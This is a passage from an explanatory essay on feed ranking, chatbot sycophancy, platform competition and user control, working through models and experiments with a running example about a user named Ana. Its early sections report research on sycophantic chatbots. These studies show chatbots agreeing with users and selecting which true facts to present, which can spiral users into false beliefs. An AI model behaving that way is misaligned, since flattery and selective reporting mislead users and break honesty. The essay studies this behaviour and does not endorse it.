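Each reply multiplies her odds on the view it supports by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. If she starts from even odds, she is more than 99% sure of a view once she has received 12 more replies for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues count it as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes that sure of the false view within 100 rounds.

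Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π, the probability that a chatbot's reply is sycophantic. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), users almost never spiraled into a false belief. These spirals were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of all users ended up convinced of the false view. A sycophantic chatbot supports whichever view a user happens to lean toward, and the user then states that view more often. For comparison, the researchers cite an estimate that current models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

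An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing evidence. This makes spirals rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to report. If Ana states the false view, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If she states the true view, she gets evidence for the false one only when both pieces support it, which has a probability of 0.4² = 16%. So if she is sure of the false view to degree p, a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot gives her evidence for it in this share of rounds:

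0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

When p is above 71%, the share exceeds one half, and true facts push her further from the truth on average. As in the feed game, she can settle in two places, with a tipping point between them.

Another remedy is to warn users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know this and try to work out how sycophantic it is. These users spiral far less often. They usually recognize a chatbot that flatters them constantly, but moderate sycophancy still misleads some of them. For users who have been warned, a chatbot restricted to true facts is more dangerous than one that makes things up, probably because selection is harder to detect than fabrication.

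In the simulations, a user doesn't have to be foolish to spiral, but the simulations can't show how common spirals are. Ana hears from no one but the chatbot and never asks it for the opposing case. She also can't leave, and no company chooses π, so the model can explain how agreement can change beliefs but not why a provider would keep supplying it.

### A sycophantic chatbot that brought people together

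The strongest evidence against an equilibrium of ever more agreement comes from an experiment on actual decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, investing savings, estimating a tax bill and judging an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided straight away, after a chat with a chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT, or after a chat with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

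The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. If people simply followed it, those who leaned in opposite directions should have moved further apart. They moved closer together instead. In standard deviations, the choices of those leaning up fell by 0.113 and the choices of those leaning down rose by 0.103, so the gap between the two groups changed by

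−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

Without a chatbot, the groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the conversations closed about a fifth of the gap. Yet 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push the groups apart.

The ordinary chatbot probably moderated users' views because 38% of its arguments still went against their leaning, and those were the arguments users were most likely to have overlooked. It also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on tasks with a correct answer. In the more sycophantic version, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning rose to 77% and the moderating effect disappeared, though the groups still didn't move apart. Sycophancy therefore influenced people, but at its usual level the useful content outweighed it. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The overall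 estimate shrank from about 0.21 to 0.13 when Conlon and Schwardmann measured participants' certainty instead of their choices on the three tasks with only two options.

Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic version either. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. All three differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. Switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 had a much larger effect, raising the share who wanted the same chatbot again by over 5 percentage points.

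Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no significant upward trend after 2024. This is some evidence that companies have not been competing to flatter users more each year. The test covered only first replies about economic decisions, so it could miss a trend in how chatbots respond when a user describes a quarrel with a friend.

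### Some validation, but not ever more

The three sets of experiments are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because they compared different things.

| Study | What people discussed | Comparison | Which they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Affirming or disapproving | Affirming |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | Sycophantic |
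| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Ordinary or extra sycophancy | Ordinary, slightly |

The measured harm, like the preference, depends on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the critical responses in their comparison condition making people more willing to apologise. The outcomes also differ, since someone can feel more justified in a quarrel after talking to a chatbot and still learn from it when deciding how much to invest.

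Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. One way to express this is to let a be the share of a chatbot's arguments that support the user, and write the user's payoff as

U = ba − ½ca²

Here b is the pleasure of support, and c measures how quickly one-sided answers become less useful. The payoff is highest at a = b/c. With b = 6 and c = 10, the user's ideal is 60% support, which gives a payoff of 1.8. A critical chatbot with 20% support gives 1.0, and a flattering one with 77% gives 1.66. This user would clearly prefer the ordinary chatbot to the critical one and slightly prefer it to the flattering one, roughly as in the experiments.

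The ideal amount should also vary with the subject. If Ana gets her tax estimate wrong, she finds out and pays for it, so c is high, but she may never find out if she is wrong about a quarrel. With c = 7.5, her ideal rises to 80%.

If users like a chatbot best at some intermediate level of agreement, that level is stable. A provider whose chatbot flatters much more than users like will do worse, as OpenAI may have feared in 2025, and so will one whose chatbot criticises much more. But the evidence for a peak comes from separate studies that used different tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a less sycophantic chatbot, so their participants might have liked that even better. Even if there is a peak on average, people may differ widely in how much agreement they like, and a chatbot that remembers its users could learn to give each of them the amount they prefer.

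### Common topics in AI news search

A chatbot could also isolate people by giving each of them different things to read, but an experiment at *The Washington Post* found the opposite for AI search answers. For *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the newspaper randomly divided 37,561 readers who used its search page in October and November 2024 into two groups. One group saw ordinary search results, and the other saw them below an AI answer that summarised and cited up to five of the newspaper's articles.

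The researchers defined shared information as the 14 most widely read of 58 topics. Readers with AI answers consumed 69% more of it, and the proportion who encountered any rose from 37% to 55%. What they consumed was also more varied, with the ten most popular topics making up a smaller share. Nearly all of the extra shared information came from the AI answers. The proportion who opened an article covering a shared topic fell slightly, to 35%.

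The study counts an answer as consumed once it appears on the screen, whether or not anyone reads it. It also measures topics, not viewpoints. If Ana asks why car-free centres succeed and a shopkeeper asks why they fail, both are reading about traffic, but each answer could still flatter the person who asked. Answers on a wide range of topics can also come from a narrow range of sources. Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat (2026), in *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search*, found that two AI search tools favoured accounts that were already prominent, though they studied only cryptocurrency and similar ventures. The *Post* experiment is therefore evidence against isolation by subject, but it provides little evidence about sycophancy.

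### Would competition help?

Users can choose among several chatbots, and in theory this can protect them even if every provider has an agenda of its own. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, model companies that care about what users end up doing. Suppose a bicycle maker and a car maker each sponsor a chatbot that advises Ana on how to travel to work. Let u be her own payoff, and let t be positive if she buys a bicycle and negative if she buys a car. The companies' payoffs are

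U₁ = u + t and U₂ = u − t

Neither company shares her interests, but the average of their payoffs is exactly u. Collina and colleagues assume more generally that some weighted combination of the providers' payoffs, give or take a constant, comes within ε of the user's. The user evaluates all the chatbots and adopts the one that serves her best. In every Nash equilibrium, she then gets at least

U* − 2ε

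where U* is what she would get from a chatbot designed purely for her benefit.

To see why, take the case where ε is zero and suppose Ana gets less than U*. Either company could offer the ideal chatbot, and she would switch to it. In equilibrium neither company gains by offering it, so both do at least as well now as they would if she had the ideal chatbot. The average of their payoffs is therefore also at least as high as it would be then. That average is Ana's own payoff, so she does at least as well as she would with the ideal chatbot, which contradicts the assumption.

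The argument works because the companies' biases cancel out. If both companies also earned e from keeping Ana in conversation, each payoff would include + e, and no weighting could remove it. The result also requires Ana to judge correctly which chatbot serves her best, but Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that distorted their judgement. Companies competing for users who choose this way would gain by making their chatbots flatter them.

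*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. If companies can tailor a chatbot to each user, a similar guarantee holds for everyone. If each company has to offer the same chatbot to all, there can be an equilibrium in which no chatbot gives anyone useful information, because a company may withhold information that would lead some users to do things it dislikes. Personalisation therefore helps users in this model, although critics of feeds usually blame it. This result also depends on the companies having sufficiently different goals. *Market Games for Generative Models* cites a less encouraging result by Raghavan, in which competing AI models tend to produce similar content, though stronger competition can counteract this.

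### Who pays for the assistant

Whether providers are also biased towards longer conversations depends on how they earn money. The leading providers rely mainly on subscriptions and businesses that pay for access, and advertising is newer. In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to test advertisements in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States. The following month Anthropic said it would keep advertisements out of its assistant, Claude.

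Suppose each reply costs the provider one cent. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves the provider with $17 after 300 replies, but only $10 after 1,000. If an advertiser instead pays two cents per reply, each extra reply adds a cent of profit. A subscription business therefore wants subscribers to renew but has no reason to keep them talking for its own sake, while a business funded by advertising is in much the same position as a social media platform.

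Providers that charge a subscription can still profit from flattery. If agreeable replies raised the share of subscribers who renew each month from 90% to 92%, the average subscription would last 12.5 months instead of 10 and bring in another $50 in fees. Business customers, by contrast, give providers a reason to make assistants accurate, because a firm that uses an assistant to check contracts or computer code loses money when the assistant approves mistakes. Providers often sell the same underlying model to both groups, so private users may benefit from this demand for accuracy. However, a company could train a more flattering version for people who want advice about their lives, and it would have more reason to do so if advertisers paid for those conversations.

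## What would have to change for users to leave

Someone who dislikes one chatbot can open another and ask the same question. Leaving a social network is harder, because the user's friends stay behind. Ana could also escape a comfortable feed without deleting the app, either by changing what it shows her or by coming to enjoy different things. Changing the feed is easier than leaving, but a feed adjusted to her liking may be just as comfortable as the old one. A change of taste would alter her payoffs in the feed game, but people can't simply decide to enjoy different things.

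### What a user gives up by leaving alone

If Ana deletes the app, she loses touch with people who post nowhere else, including a cycling club that announces its rides there. She also loses a feed ranked to suit her tastes, and a rival service would start with no record of them. In Kalra's experiment in India, users who got a random feed spent 35% less time on the platform, which suggests how much the ranking matters. Habit pulls her back too, as it did Allcott and colleagues' participants, who returned to most of their old use within six weeks of the last payment. And she would have to check the local paper, a few newsletters and the council's minutes for things the feed used to show her.

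Companies can deliberately make leaving less attractive. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a platform can attract users by making life without it worse, even if the product gets no better. TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and X doesn't let them read full threads.

### Paying for everyone to quit

The same researchers had already tried to measure how much users stay on a platform because other people are on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes 2023 experiments in which American college students put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else stayed. They then named a price for quitting when the researchers had also offered money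 to all the other participating students at their university. Finally, they chose between everyone quitting, themselves included, and everyone staying, with different sums of money attached. A student who turned down $20 so that everyone would quit was in effect paying $20 for that outcome.

A computer drew the payments, and students could not raise them by naming a higher price, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The table shows the averages for each platform's users.

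| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other students are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Economists usually take the first row as the product's value to its users, known as consumer surplus. Here that is misleading, because the first row compares using TikTok with being the only person left out. Set the value of a campus where nobody uses TikTok at zero. The average user's position on the actual campus is then −$24, and

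payment to quit alone = value of using it − value of being left out

55 = −24 − (−79)

These averages imply that, compared with a campus without TikTok, a user is $24 worse off now and would be $79 worse off as the only one not using it. Consumer surplus includes the benefit of not being left out, even though TikTok's popularity is the reason non-users are left out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do but would prefer that it didn't exist.

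Two other results support this reading. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid even more, $65 on average, for others to quit it. And when the researchers asked the same questions about navigation apps, users wanted everyone to keep them, so the method alone doesn't produce negative values. Among users who would rather live without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out when asked why they still used it. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction.

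The evidence is weaker for Instagram, where fewer than half of users would have paid for everyone to quit and the median user would have needed about $10 to accept it. The results for TikTok are also inconsistent. 60% of its users would have paid for a four-week break across the campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted a break from it without wanting it gone permanently. Only about half of the users the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. The mass deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up.

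Other conclusions drawn from people who quit one at a time may need the same correction. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues find that when people leave a network individually, what they switch to can be an unreliable guide to which services compete with it.

### Why quitting together might not last

Even if Ana's whole university agreed to give up TikTok, the agreement might not last. When the other students were asked to quit too, the average user still wanted $39 to stay off the app (second row of the table). Many would therefore be tempted to reinstall it in the first week, and each one who did would make staying away a little harder for the rest.

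A joint move would last in the original feed game, but the students' answers look more like a Prisoner's Dilemma, since many of them would rather use the app whatever the others did. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore doubt that a coordination device would be enough. An agreement might also need a way to enforce it. The $39 may overstate the difficulty, though, because the rest of the world would still have been posting, and Instagram users estimated that only 60% of their mutual friends there were fellow students.

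Smaller commitments may be easier to keep. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that groups of students could agree on hours without social media or organise phone-free events. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, which works with businesses such as large retailers to encourage people to spend time offline together. The researchers say it is an open question whether Nomo will be widely adopted.

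The trap can explain why Ana keeps the app but not why her feed agrees with her, because none of this evidence is about agreeable content in particular. The students could keep the whole platform or give it up, but they couldn't choose TikTok with different videos. A student who wanted everyone to quit might have been tired of flattery, insults or lost evenings. Many of those who stayed did so because other people were on the platform, and those people would still be there if the ranking changed.

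The cost of leaving affects how much a platform can risk. If leaving would cost Ana $55 and a new ranking made the feed worth $20 less to her, she would stay, though she might scroll less. That protects a company that fills her feed with insults, but it would equally protect one that introduced a Mixed feed and had to wait months for users to appreciate it.

### Clicking less

Ana can also keep the app and ration what she opens, which requires nobody else's cooperation. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know that content influences them and skip some of it to limit the effect. A user starts with opinion x₀, now holds opinion x, and receives a post with stance u, all on a scale from −1 to 1. The next opinion is

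after a click: αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

after skipping: (αx₀ + βx)/(α + β)

Here α is the pull of the original opinion and β is the pull of the current one. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh set α to 0.25 and β to 0.2 in their simulations. Suppose Ana's opinion on closing the city centre to cars starts at 0.4, and her feed shows her only posts from campaigners whose opinion is 1. If she opens every post, her opinion settles at about 0.81. If she then skips three posts in a row, it falls to 0.58, then 0.48, then 0.44.

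The user's payoff is λ times the average enjoyment from clicking, minus (1 − λ) times the distance between the final and original opinions. If each click gives an enjoyment of 1, opening everything eventually gives Ana

λ − (1 − λ) × 0.41

while giving up altogether brings her zero. So quitting is better than opening everything only if λ is below about 0.29, which means she cares much more about keeping her opinion than about enjoying the feed.

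Under a third policy, the user cuts back on clicking only once her opinion has drifted past some limit, then keeps clicking at the reduced rate. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that, with the right settings, this does at least as well in the long run as either extreme, and sometimes better. In their simulation of a user at −1 whose feed sends only posts at 1, this policy gives her the highest payoff of the three. The platform earns most when the user opens everything and least when she gradually stops, so her restraint puts some pressure on it.

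But this user wants protection from any influence. If a shopkeeper's careful argument moved Ana from 0.4 to 0.2, the model would treat it as a loss, just like a campaigner's slogan that moved her to 0.6. Skipping posts could keep a comfortable feed from making her more extreme, but it would also shield her existing view from good objections. The model also assumes that people return to their original opinion when they are away from the platform. If most of Ana's friends are campaigners, skipping posts might not bring her back to hers. Shirali's users, who refuse tempting items to train the algorithm, have a better chance of ending up with a different feed.

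### A protest that the platform welcomes

Users have also organised to change what other people see. On TikTok, for example, groups of readers have encouraged one another to interact with posts about marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. Of 100 people surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence someone else's feed.

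The tactic can work because platforms often use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the reactions of others. In Fedorova and colleagues' model, the platform arranges all ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. It can't show everything to everyone, so it learns only the strongest patterns in the table. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which equals √n when n people each give the same video a rating of 1 and rate nothing else.

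Suppose 900 people in Ana's city like a video about cycling and 100 like one about shops. These two patterns of preference have strengths of 30 and 10. If the platform ignores any pattern with a strength of 12 or below, it doesn't detect the second group and shows everyone the cycling video. Suppose 300 people in the first group then give the shop video a rating they don't mean.

| Cyclists' rating of the shop video | Strength of the weaker pattern | People shown the video they prefer | Sum of all ratings |
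|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 900 | 1,060 |
| 0.6 | 12.8 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| 1.2 | 17.7 | 700 | 1,360 |

A rating of 0.2 is too weak to change anything. At 0.6 the platform detects the second group and serves both correctly. At 1.2 it treats the 300 cyclists as if they prefer shops, and they no longer get their own video. Fedorova and colleagues prove more generally that the collective has to lift the minority's pattern above the platform's limit without causing the platform to treat the collective's own members as part of the minority. A well-chosen rating doesn't make the members' recommendations worse, so they need to care only slightly about the minority to take part.

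The last column shows why a platform might welcome the protest. If the platform wants accurate recommendations, a successful protest improves them. If it wants engagement, which the model measures by the sum of all ratings, the protest raises that sum by 18% in the third row. The sum keeps rising in the fourth row, where the protest has begun to do harm. The protest therefore gives the platform no reason to change its system. To put pressure on it, users would have to withhold engagement instead.

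Fedorova and colleagues also tested the tactic on data from Goodreads, a site where people record what they read. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it after adding simulated interactions with ten little-known titles and their authors. These interactions came from a very large collective, made up of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books. Recommendations improved substantially for readers with the targeted niche tastes, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

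This kind of protest makes the platform comfortable for people whose tastes it had overlooked. The shop enthusiasts now get videos about shops, while Ana, who took part, still gets videos about cycling. She would see the shop video only if she rated it above her own favourite, and few people would keep doing that unless they had come to like the video.

### Feeds ranked by users' own values

Users could also tell the platform directly what they want. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a version of X's feed with 19 sliders, one for each value on Schwartz's list. Each slider runs from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the software multiplies each score by the matching slider setting and adds up the results.

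If Ana gives "connection to nature" a weight of 1, "responsibility" 0.25 and "wealth" −0.5, a post that praises the new cycle lane and scores 5 for nature gets 5 points. A shopkeeper's post about lost takings might score 4 for wealth and 2 for responsibility, which gives −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. The post drops to the bottom of her feed, even if she never meant to exclude the shopkeepers.

In an experiment, 250 American users set the value sliders and then tried to tell the resulting feed from X's own in an unlabelled comparison. Those who had moved one slider picked correctly 73% of the time and those who had moved several 62%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Among the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, the order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

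Those participants mostly asked for more of what they already valued. Their slider settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their answers to a standard questionnaire about personal values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that such controls may leave people seeing only posts that reinforce their views. They suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual prevalence across the population, so that nobody can silence competing values completely. Another option is a bridging algorithm, which looks for posts that express opposing values but that many people still appreciate. Both remedies would reduce the control that the sliders give users.

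A slider for "tolerance" wouldn't necessarily help. Ana could turn it up and get posts praising tolerance from fellow cyclists, but none from people she disagrees with. Each participant tried the sliders in a single session, so the experiment didn't test how people would use them over time. The posts also came from X's "For You" feed, so engagement ranking had already determined which ones were available.

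### Instagram's topic settings

A simpler form of control, called "Your Algorithm", has already reached Instagram. It lists the interests that Instagram's software has inferred from a person's recent activity and lets the person add or remove topics. Instagram began testing it for its short videos, called Reels, in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

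Changes to Instagram's Reels settings can take effect quickly. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" and soon saw a video with that label at the top of Reels, although it showed skiing. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, also plans to let people choose moods, "vibes" and types of content.

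There is little public evidence on how many people use these settings. Social Media Today treated the question as open when Instagram made the Reels version more widely available. If few people use them, most feeds would stay as they are, however well the settings worked for those who did.

Topic settings are also a poor way to find disagreement. Ana can ask for more posts about cycling or local business, but a topic setting doesn't separate the best case for closing the centre from the best case against it. A mood setting could make the feed even more comfortable for her if she used it to ask for cheerful posts after a long day at work.

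### Control and taste

More control seems plainly good if the aim is to give people what they want. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) measures how well a platform does this with "pull", the value it delivers to a user as a share of the most it could deliver, given what it knows of that user's preferences. Posts further down the feed count for less because people give them less attention.

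Suppose three posts are worth 3, 2 and 1 to Ana, and the first three places in her feed have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The best order is worth 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. If an advertiser pays to put the least valuable post on top, the feed is worth 1 + 1.89 + 1 = 3.89, and pull falls to 82%.

By this measure, a perfectly comfortable feed can score 100%. If the platform has inferred from Ana's clicks that the shopkeeper's post is worth nothing to her, leaving it out does not reduce the feed's pull. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that preferences inferred from behaviour can diverge sharply from people's well-being, as with compulsive use or divisive content.

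Explicit settings can narrow that gap for people who want better content than they click on, like Kim and colleagues' young participants. But the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences still included posts attacking the other side. Control makes a feed follow its user's wishes more closely, so whether the feed becomes less comfortable depends on those wishes.

In the feed game, a fairly small change in those wishes would alter Ana's behaviour. If she came to enjoy good opposing arguments, and this added more than 1 to her payoff for seeking other views, she would start seeking them without waiting for the platform or anyone else. The platform would keep its policy until many others had done the same, so she would still have to do much of the searching herself.

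Such a change could come from outside the feed. Suppose Ana's sister opens a bakery inside the closed zone and can't get her flour delivered before nine. Ana used to scroll past the shopkeepers' complaints, but now her sister would have the same problem. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recommend letting people revisit their settings because life events can shift what they value. Ana might then move the "wealth" slider back up, and the shopkeeper's post would return to her feed because she wanted to read it.

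## What would have to change for platforms to leave

Ana's new interest in the shopkeepers changes her own feed but not the ranking formula. The company would give everyone a Mixed feed only if it expected to earn more that way. A rival, a law or a different way of charging could change its payoffs, or the company could learn that it had misjudged them. It could also find a way to move at the same time as its users, which would be enough in the original feed game.

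### Competition for careful users

If a platform fills Ana's feed with insults, a rival could win her over by leaving them out. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025) examines when this threat works, and their *Addictive Platform Design* (2026) revises the model. Two platforms, an incumbent and an entrant, each choose the share h of harmful content in their feeds, meaning content that lowers a user's well-being but keeps them on the platform longer. Users see both choices and join one platform or neither. The incumbent has an advantage, such as better data, so if both platforms choose the same h, everyone prefers the incumbent.

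A share ρ of users are rational, meaning they take the harm into account when they choose a platform. The rest are naive and ignore it. More harmful content increases the viewing time of everyone who stays, but beyond some point the rational users leave.

Suppose a user's well-being is 6 − 10h on the incumbent, 4 − 10h on the entrant and 0 on neither. Naive users notice only the 6 and the 4, so they always join the incumbent. Each user brings in 1 + h in advertising. The incumbent can show nothing but harmful content and keep only the naive users, which earns it 2(1 − ρ). Or it can keep everyone by matching the best feed the entrant could offer, a harmless one worth 4. This allows it a harmful share of 0.2 and earns it 1.2. Keeping everyone pays better when

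1.2 > 2(1 − ρ), or ρ > 0.4

If more than 40% of users are rational, all users join the incumbent and get 4, and the naive users benefit from the rational users' caution. If fewer than 20% are rational, the incumbent shows only harmful content and its naive users get −4. The entrant attracts the rational users, but because they have no good alternative, it raises its harmful share to 0.4, where they would be just as well off with no platform. Between 20% and 40%, neither platform has a fixed best choice, so both randomise.

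Suppose a law makes the incumbent share its data, which improves the entrant's feed from 4 − 10h to 5 − 10h. The table shows users' average well-being before and after the law.

| Share of rational users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| 42% | 4 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 |

In the last row, the law works as intended, because the incumbent has to cut its harmful share to 0.1 to keep everyone. In the first row, the law only lets the entrant show more harmful content before its users give up. In the middle row, the law backfires. The incumbent would now earn 1.1 by matching the better entrant but can earn 1.16 from naive users alone, so it shows only harmful content about 71% of the time. The entrant then faces less pressure and adds harmful content too, so rational users end up with about 2 and naive users with about −2.

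Banchio and colleagues prove more generally that, for given preferences, users are better off in any equilibrium where everyone joins the incumbent than in any where some join the entrant. They recommend combining help for rivals with efforts to make users more aware, such as warning labels. The 2025 version shows that if the platforms are equally good and enough users are rational, neither platform shows harmful content. But raising awareness alone can leave a strong incumbent with the whole market.

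Naive users benefit from rational ones only if the incumbent treats them alike. Banchio and colleagues note that a platform which personalises by group plays a separate game for each group. If it can use its data to identify a group with few rational users, that group gets the worst feed.

### How far this applies to agreeable content

Agreeable content needn't meet either half of the definition of harm. A photograph of a cycle lane, for example, neither keeps Ana on the platform for long nor hurts her. A campaigner's mockery of drivers might qualify as harmful if she reads a dozen such posts a night and regrets it. The driver's insult fits the definition best, if she stays to argue and later wishes she hadn't. The model therefore fits the Provocative feed better than the Agreeable one.

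Careful users also have less influence over an Agreeable feed. In the model, they restrain the incumbent because they dislike what it wants to show them. But in the feed game, an accepting user gets 5 from an Agreeable feed and 3 from a Mixed one, however well she understands the ranking. If agreeable posts both please rational users and hold their attention, the incumbent has no trade-off, and a rival can compete by offering an even more agreeable feed. Warnings would help only if comfort deprived users of something they cared about, such as the understanding Ana misses. Harm to the city's politics would not affect her choice or the company's.

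Competition could help with the coordination problem, because a new platform can start with unusually curious users. If only half of them accept whatever arrives, the earlier formulas give the platform 5 from an Agreeable feed and 5.5 from a Mixed one, so Mixed is its best choice from the first day. But the old platform then loses the users most likely to seek other views. This moves it further from the 40% it would need, so its remaining users are more firmly stuck with the Agreeable feed.

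### Ten days with fewer hostile posts

A company might also be wrong about how much its present feed earns. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder each participant's "For You" feed on X before it appeared, without the company's help. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility towards opponents or democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party, and posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

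The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. They saw their ordinary feed for three days, and the extension changed the treated participants' feeds for the next seven. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so treated participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the participant's politics.

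| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Share of posts liked, control → treated | 4.96% → 4.15% | 4.48% → 5.46% |
| Share of posts reshared, control → treated | 0.74% → 0.46% | 0.52% → 1.07% |
| Daily sessions, control → treated | 1.53 → 1.49 | 1.65 → 1.53 |

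The effects on warmth and emotions are statistically significant, while those on likes, reshares and sessions are not. Two points on a 100-point scale is a small change, but Piccardi and colleagues equate it with about three years of increase in hostility between American parties. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 0.2 to 4.1. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the survey after the experiment.

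Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, but a manager at X might not be reassured. Likes fell by about a sixth when hostile posts were scarcer. Reshares also fell, and both rose when hostile posts were more common. Time on X varied widely between participants, with a mean of 44 minutes a day and a median of 19, so an experiment of this size could easily miss an 8% loss of viewing time. That is roughly the difference in the feed game between the Provocative feed, which earned 6.5, and the Agreeable feed, which earned 6. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' longer experiment did detect a fall in time spent.

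In the second experiment, the added posts took the reader's side, like the campaigner's jokes about drivers, but they still made people angrier and sadder. Agreeing with a reader's politics is evidently not enough to make a post pleasant.

Experiments like these give a company information but don't change its payoffs. If X learned that hostile posts earned it almost nothing, it might demote them to avoid bad publicity. But that would replace the Provocative feed with the Agreeable one, and Ana still wouldn't see the shopkeeper's argument.

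### Posts that both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking might show it to her. The technologist Aviv Ovadya introduced the term in 2022 for systems that favour content approved by people who usually disagree. One way to build such a system is to split the approval a post receives into two parts:

approval = common appeal + slant × viewpoint

Let viewpoint be +1 for cyclists and −1 for shopkeepers, and suppose that 80% of the users in Ana's city are cyclists.

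| Post | Cyclists who approve | Shopkeepers who approve | All users who approve | Common appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner mocks drivers | 90% | 5% | 73% | 47.5% |
| A photograph of a dog | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A plan for early deliveries | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A shopkeeper describes lost sales | 20% | 90% | 34% | 55% |

Ranking by total approval puts the campaigner first and the shopkeeper last. Ranking by common appeal moves the shopkeeper above the campaigner, who drops to last, but it puts the dog first. A bridging feed can therefore be as comfortable as any other, because many posts that offend nobody don't challenge anybody either. To favour posts like the delivery plan, the company would have to apply the method only to contested subjects, or ask people whether they had learned something from a post.

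X uses this kind of calculation for Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes adding context to posts and rate one another's notes. The software infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings and publishes a note only if it appeals enough to raters with different viewpoints. Meta adopted X's published algorithm for a similar scheme in the United States in 2025. Bridging clearly works on a large scale for this purpose, although most proposed notes never appear because too few people on both sides rate them as helpful. Ranking a feed is a harder test because volunteers rate notes for helpfulness, whereas Ana on the train is choosing how to spend ten minutes, and a note can succeed without increasing viewing time.

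Bridging changes what the software is optimized for, but the company's revenue still depends on the resulting feed. The company could gain indirectly through creators. If the campaigner needed some shopkeepers' approval to reach a large audience, he would have a reason to drop the ridicule and argue his case. A small trial wouldn't show that response, so the obstacle is partly coordination.

### Laws that require another feed

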